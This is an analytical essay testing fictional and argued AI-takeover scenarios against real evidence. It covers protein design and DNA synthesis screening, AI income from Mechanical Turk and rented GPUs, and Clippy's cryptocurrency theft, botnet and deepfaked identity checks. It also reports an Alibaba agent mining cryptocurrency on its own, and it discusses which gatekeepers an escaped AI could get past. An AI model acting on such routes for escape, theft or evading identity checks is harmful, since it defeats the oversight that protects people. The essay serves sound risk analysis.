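In late 2020 AlphaFold 2, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, won the prediction contest by a wide margin. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, according to Exxact's *What are Proteins?*, and the organisers consider a score of about 90 roughly as good as a laboratory measurement. DeepMind trained it in a few weeks on the equivalent of one or two hundred graphics chips. Yudkowsky was therefore right, despite many people's doubts, that a program far short of superintelligence could predict protein structures, and it ran on hardware that a large company could easily afford.

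AlphaFold's method fits the story less well, because it learned from measured structures rather than working out the shapes by pure thought. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures from a public databank, the product of half a century of experiments by thousands of researchers. An AI predicting something nobody had measured, such as how twenty new proteins will assemble in a beaker, would have no such databank to learn from.

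AlphaFold also solves the contestant's problem rather than the AI's, because it predicts a shape from a sequence. Other programs work in the opposite direction, proposing new proteins for a given purpose, and have improved quickly since 2022. In late 2023 the National Academies' *Charting a Responsible Future in AI and Biosecurity*, a reading packet for a webinar, listed a *Nature* article on "transformative" AI that designs proteins on demand and another article on the first AI-designed drugs falling short in the clinic. Designers still have laboratories make and test many candidates to find a few that work. Most of the proteins they design are static or bind to something, which is useful in a medicine but far from a machine that builds other machines.

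The timeline in the 2006 story begins when the AI becomes able to solve protein folding. Researchers have had AlphaFold since 2021, along with couriers, beakers and much more money than Yudkowsky's AI, and nobody has made a programmable protein machine in a week or in five years. This isn't a fair test of the whole story, because AlphaFold only predicts protein structures and Yudkowsky meant a mind that could do everything. It does show that folding, the step sceptics attacked for years, was the easy one and wasn't what held nanotechnology back.

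### titotal's objection

Few people had examined the nanotechnology step in similar detail until September 2023, when a physicist who writes online as titotal looked for the science behind diamondoid bacteria. As far as he could tell, Yudkowsky had coined the phrase himself. It draws on Drexler's idea of building objects from diamond-like carbon by pressing atoms into place a few at a time. titotal found a small group of enthusiasts who had published computer simulations of this process, but no experiment that had built diamond that way. A British laboratory had received public funding to try, and had got further with silicon than with diamond. By his account, there had been little further work since then.

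He concluded that an AI would need a long programme of experiments, with equipment and people, before it had anything to release, and that it could hardly run the programme quickly or in secret. In another post that year he explained why thinking harder would not remove the need for experiments. Physicists know the equations that govern molecules, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Any computer therefore has to approximate, and someone has to check the approximations against real materials.

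Defenders of the story replied that diamond was only an example. Yudkowsky had called his 2022 version a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would do at least this well and would probably find something better. A bacterium is a self-copying machine made largely of protein, so such machines are possible, and titotal himself thought work with proteins and DNA looked more promising. Others pointed out that very few people had ever worked on Drexler's idea, so its lack of results was weak evidence of what a serious effort could achieve.

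The point about numbers is fair, but a neglected field also leaves the AI with hardly any measurements to start from, whereas AlphaFold had many. The argument that diamond was just an example protects the conclusion but makes the story less persuasive. The 2006 version persuaded people partly because it was specific, and "something better" has no supplier, delivery time or laboratory record to look up.

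Yudkowsky and Soares still defend the nanotechnology scenario. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the supplement to their 2025 book, begins by arguing that scientists have predicted many inventions decades or even centuries before anyone built them. That is true, and it supports the claim that advanced nanotechnology is possible. But decades usually passed between the prediction and the machine, and inventors spent much of that time trying things that failed. Yudkowsky and titotal disagree about how much experimentation can be replaced by thought. Yudkowsky thinks enough of it can that a single mailed order might be sufficient, while titotal thinks not much can. AlphaFold is some evidence for both of them, since it learned to predict protein structures without new experiments, but only by training on structures that laboratories had already worked out.

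### Ordering DNA in 2026

Proteins have become far cheaper to order. *Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, one customer's notes on a laboratory that runs experiments for remote clients, gives a quoted price of $39 per protein. That includes making up to 1,800 letters of DNA and producing the protein without living cells. In 2006, DNA of that length would have cost around $1,800 or more on its own. The same company's robots also mix liquids, so in 2026 the AI might not need the stranger to mix them in a beaker, though the supplier would keep records of the work.

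Suppliers' checks have also improved. Several large DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen their customers and orders. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the process in the 2026 article *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The supplier compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack calls the arrangement useful but "largely an honor system", because a company that skips the checks may win the order from one that does them.

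Tests of the system have gone badly. In 2023, MIT researchers placed test orders with 38 suppliers, with the FBI's knowledge, and nearly all sent material they should have questioned. In October 2025, a Microsoft team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that some screening tools missed many altered versions of harmful proteins, which the team had designed with AI, on computers only. The team spent months repairing the tools with their makers before publishing, and the repaired tools caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work.

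American law on screening has moved from advice towards requirement. Federal guidance has existed since 2010, and in 2024 the White House tied it to research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026. That was fifteen months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. The new policy requires anyone who takes federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers.

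Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, so suppliers will no longer attest to their own screening. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and an AI with its own money would presumably place orders as one of these.

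Drew Endy, now at Stanford, was trying twenty years ago to stop a newspaper from buying smallpox DNA. He called the change real progress, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of the policy, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objected that the rules apply only in the United States, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

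Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a similar bill, and neither is law. The British government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a larger biotechnology law. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules may lead foreign suppliers to screen anyway, because they want American customers.

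All these rules are meant to stop people who want a known pathogen or toxin. For an AI ordering proteins that match nothing on any list, the main obstacle would be the check on the customer's identity, which Yudkowsky's story never mentions. The American policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, where no supplier checks the order. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. An AI that got control of a laboratory with one of these machines would therefore still face screening.

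## From 2017: rented cloud computers and paid online tasks

Yudkowsky never explained how his AI pays for its DNA. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology physicist Max Tegmark, opens with a story in which an AI called Prometheus is making a million dollars a day within one weekend. It does paid tasks on an Amazon website, using computers rented from another part of Amazon. Both services were real, and outside researchers had measured the market for these tasks, so readers can check the story's figures.

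### Prometheus makes its first million

Nautilus magazine also published the prologue, as *The Last Invention of Man*. In it, the Omegas, a secret team inside a large technology company, have built Prometheus, an AI that is worse than people at most things but extremely good at programming AI systems. They wanted that skill because they believe Good's argument about an intelligence explosion. They start Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once, by 2 p.m. it has reached version 5.0, and by nightfall the team is ready to make money with it.

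The Omegas begin with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where customers, called requesters, pay strangers a few cents for small jobs such as transcribing a recording or labelling a photograph. Prometheus can do about half the categories of task acceptably. For each category it writes a small program that does only that job, and the Omegas run the programs on computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). They earn more than two dollars from Mechanical Turk for every dollar they spend on computers. The requesters pay after about eight hours, and the Omegas spend the money on more computers and double it again. By the time they earn about $1 million a day, they are running short of tasks, and they stop expanding for fear of attracting attention.

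These jobs also suit the Omegas because they don't trust Prometheus, which they keep on machines with no internet connection. The programs it writes have to run on Amazon's computers, so the team seals each one inside a simulated computer with no keyboard, screen or network. For a transcription, one audio file goes in and one text file comes out, and then the system wipes everything and reinstalls the program. They couldn't seal a video game this way because it needs full use of the player's machine, so they drop a plan to sell games, which they thought might turn $1 million into $250 million in about eight days.

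On Sunday night the Omegas watch Prometheus's first animated film, which used most of that day's $1 million in computer time. They then start a media company, and its profits pay for research laboratories, data centres, news channels and eventually politicians, until an alliance they control governs the world.

### What the two services sold

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in November 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, called the idea "artificial artificial intelligence". A computer program could send people a task that was easy for them but hard for computers, and get the answer back as if another program had produced it.

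*Research in the Crowdsourcing Age, a Case Study* (Hitlin, 2016) examined the tasks that requesters posted during one week in December 2015. In 37 per cent of the task groups, workers copied information from a picture, often a photograph of a sales receipt. Transcription accounted for 26 per cent, and classifying things and answering surveys for 13 per cent each. Sixty-one per cent of the groups paid ten cents or less per task. Tegmark's examples are therefore accurate, and a program that could read receipts, type up recordings and sort pictures would have covered about three quarters of the task groups. A program could also fill in a survey, but the researcher is paying to learn what a person thinks.

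AWS began renting out computers by the hour in 2006. When *Life 3.0* came out in August 2017, anyone with a payment card could rent a machine with one GPU for 90 cents an hour, or a small ordinary server for about ten cents. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used a browser add-on to follow 2,676 workers through 3.8 million tasks. The median worker made about two dollars an hour, counting unpaid time such as work on tasks they never submitted. A program working at that speed would have earned about two dollars from 90 cents of GPU time, so a return of two dollars for every dollar spent is believable.

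### The sums behind the weekend

Tegmark's three growth figures are consistent. Money that grows by 9 per cent an hour doubles in eight hours, because 1.09 to the eighth power is 1.99, and grows about eightfold in 24 hours.

He doesn't give the starting sum, but it can be worked out from his other figures. Suppose the Omegas earn their $1 million on the Sunday and take the profit out as it arrives. Their money doubles every eight hours, so each dollar earns three that day, and they need about $330,000 that morning. From eight on Friday evening to eight on Sunday morning is 36 hours, or four and a half doublings, which multiplies money about 23 times. They must have begun with roughly $15,000, which a few company credit cards would cover.

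Renting enough computers is a bigger difficulty. The Omegas get back two dollars for each one they spend, so to make a profit of $1 million a day they must also spend $1 million a day. At 90 cents an hour, that pays for about 46,000 GPUs running around the clock. AWS took in about $48 million a day from all its customers in 2017, so the Omegas would have been about 2 per cent of its business. Amazon also limited new customers to about twenty ordinary machines at once, and far fewer with GPUs, and its staff had to approve anything above that. Even the opening $15,000 would have paid for some 2,000 GPU machines for eight hours, far more than the limit allowed.

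A large technology company could have arranged higher limits in advance, and cheaper machines might have handled the receipts, but Amazon's staff would certainly have noticed the customer. Rented computing was available for a modest version of the plan, but the plan is larger than that by Sunday, so this step is a stretch.

### Could Mechanical Turk pay a million dollars a day?

Panagiotis Ipeirotis of New York University wrote a program that read the site's list of open tasks every hour from January 2009 to April 2010. *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace* reports that on the median day, requesters posted $1,040 worth of tasks and workers completed $1,155 worth. Over the sixteen months he counted a total of $529,259, about half of what the Omegas make on the Sunday. His program missed tasks that appeared and closed between its hourly checks, and it counted a task once even if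 the requester wanted ten people to do it, so he claimed only to have the right order of magnitude. Ten times his daily figures would be less than $12,000.

The market grew after that, but Amazon did not publish its size. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, estimated the number of workers with a method that biologists use to count animals. They posted a five-cent survey every fifteen minutes for 28 months and counted how often the same people answered. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. In June, 2,828 did, and 593 of them (21 per cent) had also answered in April. If April's workers made up 21 per cent of all workers, there were about 13,400 in total.

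That answer is far too low, because some people use the site constantly and turn up in every sample, which makes the overlap large and the population look small. When the researchers allowed for differences in how active people were, they estimated that about 178,800 people used the site over the whole period and about 2,450 were available at any moment. In the month the book came out, Amazon was advertising more than 500,000.

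If 2,450 people were working at any given time and earned the mean wage that Hara and colleagues found, $3.13 an hour, the whole market paid roughly $184,000 a day. The 2,450 is unreliable because in practice it reflects how many people took the survey in a typical month. The researchers posted only about 2,900 surveys a month, so the number could hardly have come out much higher.

The other estimate does not rely on it. The workers who used the add-on earned an average of $95.96 each over an average of 70 days, or $1.38 a day. If all 178,800 people had earned that much, the total would have been about $247,000 a day. That total is probably too high, because people who install a tool to track their wages are likely to be keener than most, and because many of the 178,800 had left by the end.

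In 2017 the entire market paid workers something like $200,000 a day. Prometheus can do only about half the task categories, and if those accounted for half the money, it could earn at most about $100,000 a day. Tegmark was right that the Omegas would run out of tasks, but his limit was about ten times too high.

Demand was limited too. An average of 1,278 requesters were active each day in 2015, according to the Pew Research Center, which published Hitlin's study. Each would have had to spend about $780 a day for payments to total $1 million. In the December week, only 294 requesters posted anything, and five companies accounted for 53 per cent of the task groups. Those five would have been the first to notice if their receipts started coming back within minutes. A faster service would eventually have attracted bigger customers, but almost certainly not between Friday and Sunday.

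With a daily limit of $100,000, the Omegas would have reached it before dawn on Saturday and had a little under $200,000 by Sunday night. The film would have had to wait another week or so, a small delay in a plan that takes years. They could also have asked their company's chief financial officer for the money, which Tegmark calls awkward but not impossible, since the chief executive is in on the secret. So although the Mechanical Turk step is a stretch, the story could easily replace it.

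The later steps in the story need much more from the world and have less to support them. The media company takes in $10 million a day after one month and more than $100 million a day after three. Netflix was taking in about $32 million a day ten years after it began streaming. A reviewer in New Left Review complained that Tegmark "has no time" for the practical difficulty of building a superintelligence, and in the prologue Prometheus gets past it in a day. Tegmark worked out the cash flow more carefully than anything else in the prologue, but the Omegas need the superintelligence more than the money.

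### Whose names are on the accounts

Humans hold every account in this story and commit the fraud, so Prometheus never has to get past an identity check. In the months before the launch, the Omegas set up shell companies and open thousands of Mechanical Turk accounts under invented names. Prometheus's programs then work under those names. The Omegas also make up film producers in distant towns to explain where the cartoons come from.

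Opening the accounts would have been easy because, as Hitlin notes, a person only had to register with Amazon to start accepting tasks. Earning much from them would have been harder, because requesters could restrict tasks to workers in particular countries or to those with a good record, such as 95 per cent of past work approved. The Omegas had months to build such records, but somebody would have had to do the work by hand. To be paid in cash, a worker in the United States needed a bank account and had to give Amazon tax details. In many other countries Amazon paid only in gift cards. Thousands of invented people would have needed either thousands of bank accounts or a few shared ones, and sharing accounts is a familiar sign of fraud.

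The accounts would also have looked strange. If "thousands" means as many as 10,000, each account would have to earn $100 a day for them to make $1 million in a day. At the mean wage, that would take 32 hours. Only 4 per cent of the workers Hara and colleagues followed averaged more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and even at that rate an account would have had to work almost fourteen hours every day. Amazon had good reason to investigate thousands of such accounts, since its requesters were paying for human answers.

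In the prologue, people take over the world with an AI's help. An AI acting alone would have to get onto the internet before it could earn anything, and nobody would have spent months preparing accounts for it. Tegmark thinks Prometheus would escape sooner or later. In one escape described later in the book, it imitates the dead wife of one of the Omegas until he connects her old laptop. After escaping, it would still need identities of its own, or computing time it could steal.

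### From odd jobs to ordinary employment

Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument assumes an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, running as several hundred million copies with skills like those of software engineers, scientists and financial traders. The copies earn money, rent more computers with it and run more copies, until their economy is at least as large as the human one. In a footnote he adds that an AI might not need human allies to rent the servers, since it could impersonate a customer and nobody has to appear in person to rent from Amazon. He suggests that to outsiders this might look like some people renting servers for a trading business. His version doesn't depend on any particular website, and it avoids Tegmark's problem because the world's payroll is much larger than a market in ten-cent tasks. But the copies would need most of that payroll. A World Bank report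 that Hitlin cites put all online outsourcing at about $2 billion in 2013 and predicted at most $25 billion by 2020. Divided among 300 million copies, $25 billion comes to $83 a year each. The copies would need regular professional work, and employers generally want to know who they are paying. Karnofsky's main scenario avoids this difficulty because companies run the copies openly and sell what they produce, so the AI doesn't need to pose as anyone until it turns on its owners.

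Part of Tegmark's premise has since come true. In 2023, researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, hired 44 people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of them had used a language model. The requesters had no simple way to tell. But anyone could use the same model, so a requester could have used it directly instead of hiring workers. Prometheus makes money only because nobody else has such an AI, so the Omegas' secrecy protects their profit as well as their safety.

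Longer jobs have proved harder. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as product designs, animations and data analysis. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of them. Later models have done better. The test used whole projects that took people many hours, so an AI could have earned money from smaller jobs long before it could complete these.

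### Renting computers in 2026

Renting a GPU is still easy. In late 2025 and early 2026, specialist companies charged roughly two to four dollars an hour for an H100 or H200, Nvidia chips built for running large AI models, and the biggest cloud companies often charged more. These chips are far more powerful than the one that cost 90 cents an hour in 2017.

How much an AI would pay to run itself depends mainly on the size of its weights. Open-weight models, whose weights are published so that anybody can run them, give an idea of the cost. DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025, takes up about 700 gigabytes and fits on a server with eight H200 chips. At $2 to $4 per chip per hour, that server costs $16 to $32 an hour, or between $140,000 and $280,000 a year. An escaped AI about the size of DeepSeek-R1 could therefore keep itself running on the income of one or two well-paid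 professionals, if it could find the work. Newer open models are more capable, and some are larger.

The cost per copy is much lower, because one server can answer many users at once. At its launch, DeepSeek charged $2.19 for every million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) that R1 wrote. A copy that writes 30 tokens a second produces 108,000 in an hour, for about 24 cents. A copy doing real work would cost more, because long documents cost extra to read, but the median worker on Mechanical Turk was making two dollars an hour. If pay had stayed the same, the Omegas' return of two dollars for one would have risen to about eight. Pay would soon fall, though, because requesters can buy the same 24-cent hour.

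Small customers still face few checks. A typical provider asks for an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and checks more carefully when a customer wants hundreds of GPUs. The US government has been trying to change this since January 2021. On the last full day of his first term, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write identification rules for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because he was worried about foreign hackers who rented servers in the United States under false names.

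The department published its proposal three years later, in January 2024. Providers would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, and verify the customer's identity. They would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, a requirement President Biden had added in his 2023 order on AI. Americans would be exempt, but providers would have to ask every customer to find out who was American. The proposal stalled after public comments closed that April. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, but left his own 2021 order in place.

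Congress has focused more on what foreign customers can rent than on who they are. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

An AI that rented servers while posing as a small American business would fall outside both measures unless the provider checked its identity documents. The 2024 proposal would have required many providers to do so, and the AI would then have needed a stolen identity or a person willing to sign for it. Criminals use both methods at banks, even though banks have had to identify their customers for decades.

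## From 2022: cryptocurrency and stolen computing time

The secret key to a cryptocurrency account is a very large number, and any program can make one offline in a fraction of a second. The program then works out a public address from the key, where other people can send money. No company has to approve the account, so since Bitcoin started in 2009, a writer has been able to give an AI an account in one sentence. The Omegas in Tegmark's story needed months and thousands of invented people before Amazon would pay them.

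Banks can freeze accounts and reverse payments, but generally nobody can do either on a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, because thousands of computers keep copies of it and no single party controls them. Marino and Juels (2025) make this point in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* and argue that a model able to get cryptocurrency can in effect get resources of any kind. Tests of whether a model could survive and copy itself on its own already include setting up a Bitcoin wallet, which is easier than getting money to put in it.

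### Anonymous payment before Bitcoin

Anonymous payment over the internet is older than Bitcoin. Douglas Jackson, an American cancer doctor, started e-gold in 1996. Its customers sent each other claims on gold that the company kept in vaults, and opening an account required little more than an email address. By the mid-2000s e-gold was moving about $2 billion a year. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2006 story could therefore have held money without a bank, though it would have had trouble finding a DNA company that accepted e-gold. American prosecutors charged the company in 2007, it pleaded guilty in 2008, and the service closed soon afterwards.

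Much of the trade moved to Liberty Reserve in Costa Rica, which asked new customers for a name, an address and a date of birth but did not check them. An undercover American agent opened an account as "Joe Bogus" of "123 Fake Main Street". When the authorities shut the service down in May 2013, prosecutors said it had about a million users and had laundered more than $6 billion.

So a storyteller could have given an AI an anonymous account well before 2009. But each service depended on a company that kept all the balances, and the money stopped moving when police arrested the owners. Bitcoin has no owner to arrest, so an AI's money would be harder to take away. The money would also be easier to follow in some ways, because anyone can read Bitcoin's ledger, whereas Liberty Reserve's books were private until investigators seized them.

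### Clippy's week

The best-known story to use all this is *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who follows AI research closely. A researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook, leaves an experiment running overnight, and it produces an unusually capable model. The model has read old web pages about an evil AI called Clippy, begins to suspect that it is Clippy, and copies its weights out through a badly built website. Within a week it exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency to create coins for itself, spends the proceeds on cloud computers, and uses those to find a bug in the Linux operating system. It takes over about a billion machines, provokes quarrels among the people who might stop it, destroys a government's rival AI, and trains a much better successor, Clippy2. Within a month, nanomachines and the remaining nuclear missiles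 are killing the last humans.

Branwen asks readers to imagine this using "solely known sorts of NN & scaling effects". NN means neural networks, and scaling effects are the gains from making them larger and training them for longer. He links dozens of research papers to support the details. The events of the first night fit this limit, though they require a lot of luck. By Tuesday, Clippy has discovered a training method better than any known one, which finishes decades of work in days. This method breaks the limit, and Clippy2 depends on it.

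Some readers on the forum LessWrong had trouble with even the first night of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. One who knew many of the cited papers could not work out how the parts of the experiment fitted together. Another complained that many links did not support the claims attached to them, though other readers disputed his main example. The rule does not cover money or computers, which have to be checked separately.

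### Fifty million dollars an hour

Clippy's first theft is realistic. In 2017 the developers of Monero, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, fixed a flaw that would have let someone create coins unnoticed, and in 2019 the developers of Zcash announced that they had fixed a similar one. A reader who had worked on this kind of cryptography objected that no practical system uses the type of arithmetic that contains Branwen's fictional bug. Branwen replied that the industry makes embarrassing mistakes all the time. The reader was probably right about the arithmetic, but this matters little because Branwen could have used one of the real flaws instead.

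Clippy inflates a currency worth a few billion dollars by more than 20 per cent and has several hundred million dollars by Saturday. Selling that much of a small currency in a day would drive its price down, so the sum is optimistic. Cloud companies also mostly take payment by card or invoice, so Clippy would have to exchange the coins for ordinary money or find people to pay on its behalf.

Clippy then spends $50 million an hour on rented computers. In 2022, companies worldwide spent about $240 billion on cloud infrastructure, or $27 million an hour. Clippy is therefore spending nearly twice as much as all other customers combined, though it can rent only the computers they leave idle. The whole market did not reach $50 million an hour until about late 2025. Branwen sets the story in an unnamed later year, when there may be more computers to rent, but this step is very implausible by the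 standards of 2022.

He is more careful about gatekeepers than most storytellers. He knows that new accounts have spending limits and that a large customer has to talk to a sales representative, so Clippy makes video calls with a synthetic face and chats about the office furniture. It passes identity checks with stolen credentials, some of which it gets by paying users to hack themselves. The faked calls in the 2022 story anticipated a real fraud in early 2024, when an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other people were fakes.

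### A billion hijacked computers

Clippy can also steal computing time, as P-1 did in Ryan's novel. The Linux bug it uses closely resembles Dirty Pipe, a real flaw that became public in March 2022, the month Branwen posted the story. Dirty Pipe let someone who could already run programs on a machine take full control of it, but it did not let anyone in from outside, so Clippy would have needed a second flaw to get in.

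The number of machines is a larger problem. In 2016 the Mirai worm took over roughly 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices, and the largest known networks of hijacked computers have had perhaps ten or twenty million machines. Branwen gets to a billion by counting devices with enough computing power, such as those with separate graphics chips. Factories make over 100 million of these chips a year, but nearly all personal computers that have them run Windows, which a Linux bug does not affect. Billions of Android phones do run Linux, but they have little memory and run on batteries.

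One reader, who had written programs for supercomputers, thought it absurd that Clippy, spread over scattered cloud machines, could run within a factor of 100,000 of its original speed. He said that computers inside a supercomputer exchange messages in less than 100 nanoseconds, while those in different clouds take tens of milliseconds. Branwen replied that much of Clippy's work is search, in which each machine tries out possibilities separately and the machines rarely need to exchange data. Volunteers' home computers had trained the Go program Leela Zero in this way. He added that researchers who trained small models on volunteers' machines had measured a slowdown of about five times, and that a thief with so much hardware can tolerate wasting most of it.

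The reader's figure is too harsh, because a computer can do useful work while it waits for a message. But Clippy's size is a problem for Branwen's answer. Its weights take up 50 terabytes, so a single copy would need about 6,250 gaming computers with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory each, passing results over home internet connections at every step. The story's solution is a version that is 1 per cent of the size and only 1 per cent less capable, but that version would still need more than 60 computers per copy.

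Later research has made Branwen's story somewhat more plausible. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on machines spread over three continents and kept them busy most of the time. But the model was small, and the machines were in data centres with good connections. Hijacking some computers was possible in 2022, but getting a billion of them to work together is much less plausible.

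Another reader thought the authorities could shut down the internet's main exchange points and data centres within minutes, though at great expense. Branwen answered that Russia had spent about a decade trying to gain partial control over its own network, and that Ukraine's forces were operating drones through satellite links. The reader doubted that Russia was trying as hard as a government would if human survival were at stake. No government has tried such a shutdown, so neither example settles whether it would work.

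Without money, Clippy could still look for its bug on stolen machines, but more slowly. The hijacked machines are harder to replace than the money, because Clippy2 is trained on them. When the argument turned to computing power, Branwen suggested that Clippy might seize a supercomputer instead.

Criminals have long hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, earning new coins by doing the calculations that keep the ledger secure. At least one AI has tried it too. Marino and Juels report that researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Clippy, by contrast, uses money to get computing time.

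### What human thieves have managed

Clippy's second theft, on Sunday, takes half a billion dollars by tricking employees of a game company, who will not notice for a week. This closely resembles a real theft in March 2022, when thieves took more than $500 million from Ronin, a network belonging to the makers of the game *Axie Infinity*, and the company noticed six days later. American investigators blamed North Korea. Branwen had posted the story before the company noticed the theft, so he seems to have added the line afterwards.

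Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has twice compared theft by AIs to theft by North Korea, with different co-authors each time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that rogue AIs could steal cryptocurrency and money from bank accounts, much as North Korea "already steals billions". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the comparison under the heading "Rogue State Tactics" and adds that an AI might improve on these methods, using the money to pay for more ambitious projects while it spreads copies of itself through data centres.

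North Korea's thefts have since grown. *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, by TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency for police forces and banks, counts 100 thefts since 2017. Five of them account for $9.1 billion of the total. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) and PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026) report earlier counts by TRM and its competitor Chainalysis.

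| Period | Stolen by North Korean groups | Share of all cryptocurrency hacking | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | 61% | Chainalysis, in CoinGeek |
| 2025 | Just over $2 billion | Just under 60% | Chainalysis, in PC Gamer |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | 66% | TRM, in CoinGeek |
| January to 30 October 2026 | $7.4 billion | 85% | TRM Labs |

Chainalysis had counted a total of $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, while TRM's figures imply about $5.4 billion. Both totals depend on estimates of who stole what, and coins also change in value between the theft and the count.

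Most of the 2026 total comes from one theft. On the afternoon of 29 October, thieves took about $6.4 billion from wallets belonging to Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how the thieves raced to convert the money before it was frozen. Billions of the stolen dollars were in stablecoins, tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, which the companies that issue them can freeze. The thieves spent nearly 20 minutes swapping $325 million of stablecoins for about $285 million of ether, which nobody can freeze in that way, and lost about 12 per cent because they were in a hurry. The money had begun to leave Binance at about 4.20 p.m. Eastern Time, and the freezes started by 5.14 p.m.

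Sinkewicz (2026), in *US authorities freeze billions in stolen Binance crypto*, put the frozen sum at more than $2.7 billion on 12 November. By 20 November it was $2.85 billion, about 45 per cent of the total, according to the tracing company Elliptic, cited in UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. Another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the theft, so roughly $1.1 billion was neither frozen nor in those wallets. Elliptic found little sign that anyone had turned the stolen coins into cash. Clippy turns its coins into computing time between Friday and Saturday, but after three weeks these experienced thieves had mostly moved theirs around.

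Nobody outside North Korea knows how many people worked on the Binance theft. South Korea has estimated the North's whole hacking force at more than 8,000, but many of them do other work. Binance said the attack began with a job interview and that the thieves then spent months getting into its systems. Laundering the money takes more people. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Charged with Laundering Over $100 Million in Cryptocurrency* concerns the proceeds of a single theft in 2018. *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit 280 Cryptocurrency Accounts*, also from the department, describes money from two more thefts passing through Chinese traders who buy and sell coins privately. Four Americans and a Ukrainian identity dealer later pleaded guilty in cases that the department linked to North Korea's fundraising.

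An AI could probably do much of this work itself, since software is good at the tedious job of moving coins through thousands of wallets. It would also need cash less than a government that wants to import fuel and machine parts, if it could find suppliers who take cryptocurrency. But North Korea's thieves live in a country that will not hand them over, and they can leave their coins alone for years. An escaped AI would have to pay for computers every month, and the police could switch those computers off.

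The record is therefore good evidence that an AI with strong hacking skills could steal a fortune, but weaker evidence that it could spend the money quickly. Clippy's theft is plausible, though turning the coins into computing power within a day is a stretch.

### Who can still stop a payment

The public ledger doesn't block anyone, but it helps every gatekeeper trace payments. Elliptic followed the Binance money through more than 27,000 wallets and about 90,000 transactions. Thieves use mixing services, which pool many people's coins to hide who owns which. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on the two technologies, examines blockchain programs that could automatically pay a reward for a crime, such as vandalising the Washington Monument. It concludes that tracing payments and blacklisting tainted coins can work against these programs, except where privacy tools hide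 the payments.

Exchanges, where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money, are the most familiar gatekeepers. Most rich countries require them to check their customers' identities, though for years some did so badly. In 2023 Binance and its chief executive pleaded guilty, and the company admitted breaking American laws against money laundering and sanctions evasion, according to *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*. A careful exchange can be fooled too. Suspects in another North Korean case sent stolen money to exchange accounts opened with fake Malaysian identity documents, according to The Block's *North Koreans posed as US citizens to steal crypto and data*.

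Stablecoin issuers have the most direct power, because they can freeze tokens in a wallet without knowing who owns it. They froze most of the money that was stopped after the Binance theft, but they acted on tips from tracing firms and the police. An AI that earned stablecoins quietly would not prompt such tips. Marino and Juels point out that criminals still launder a lot of money through stablecoins, which suggests that the freezes have limits.

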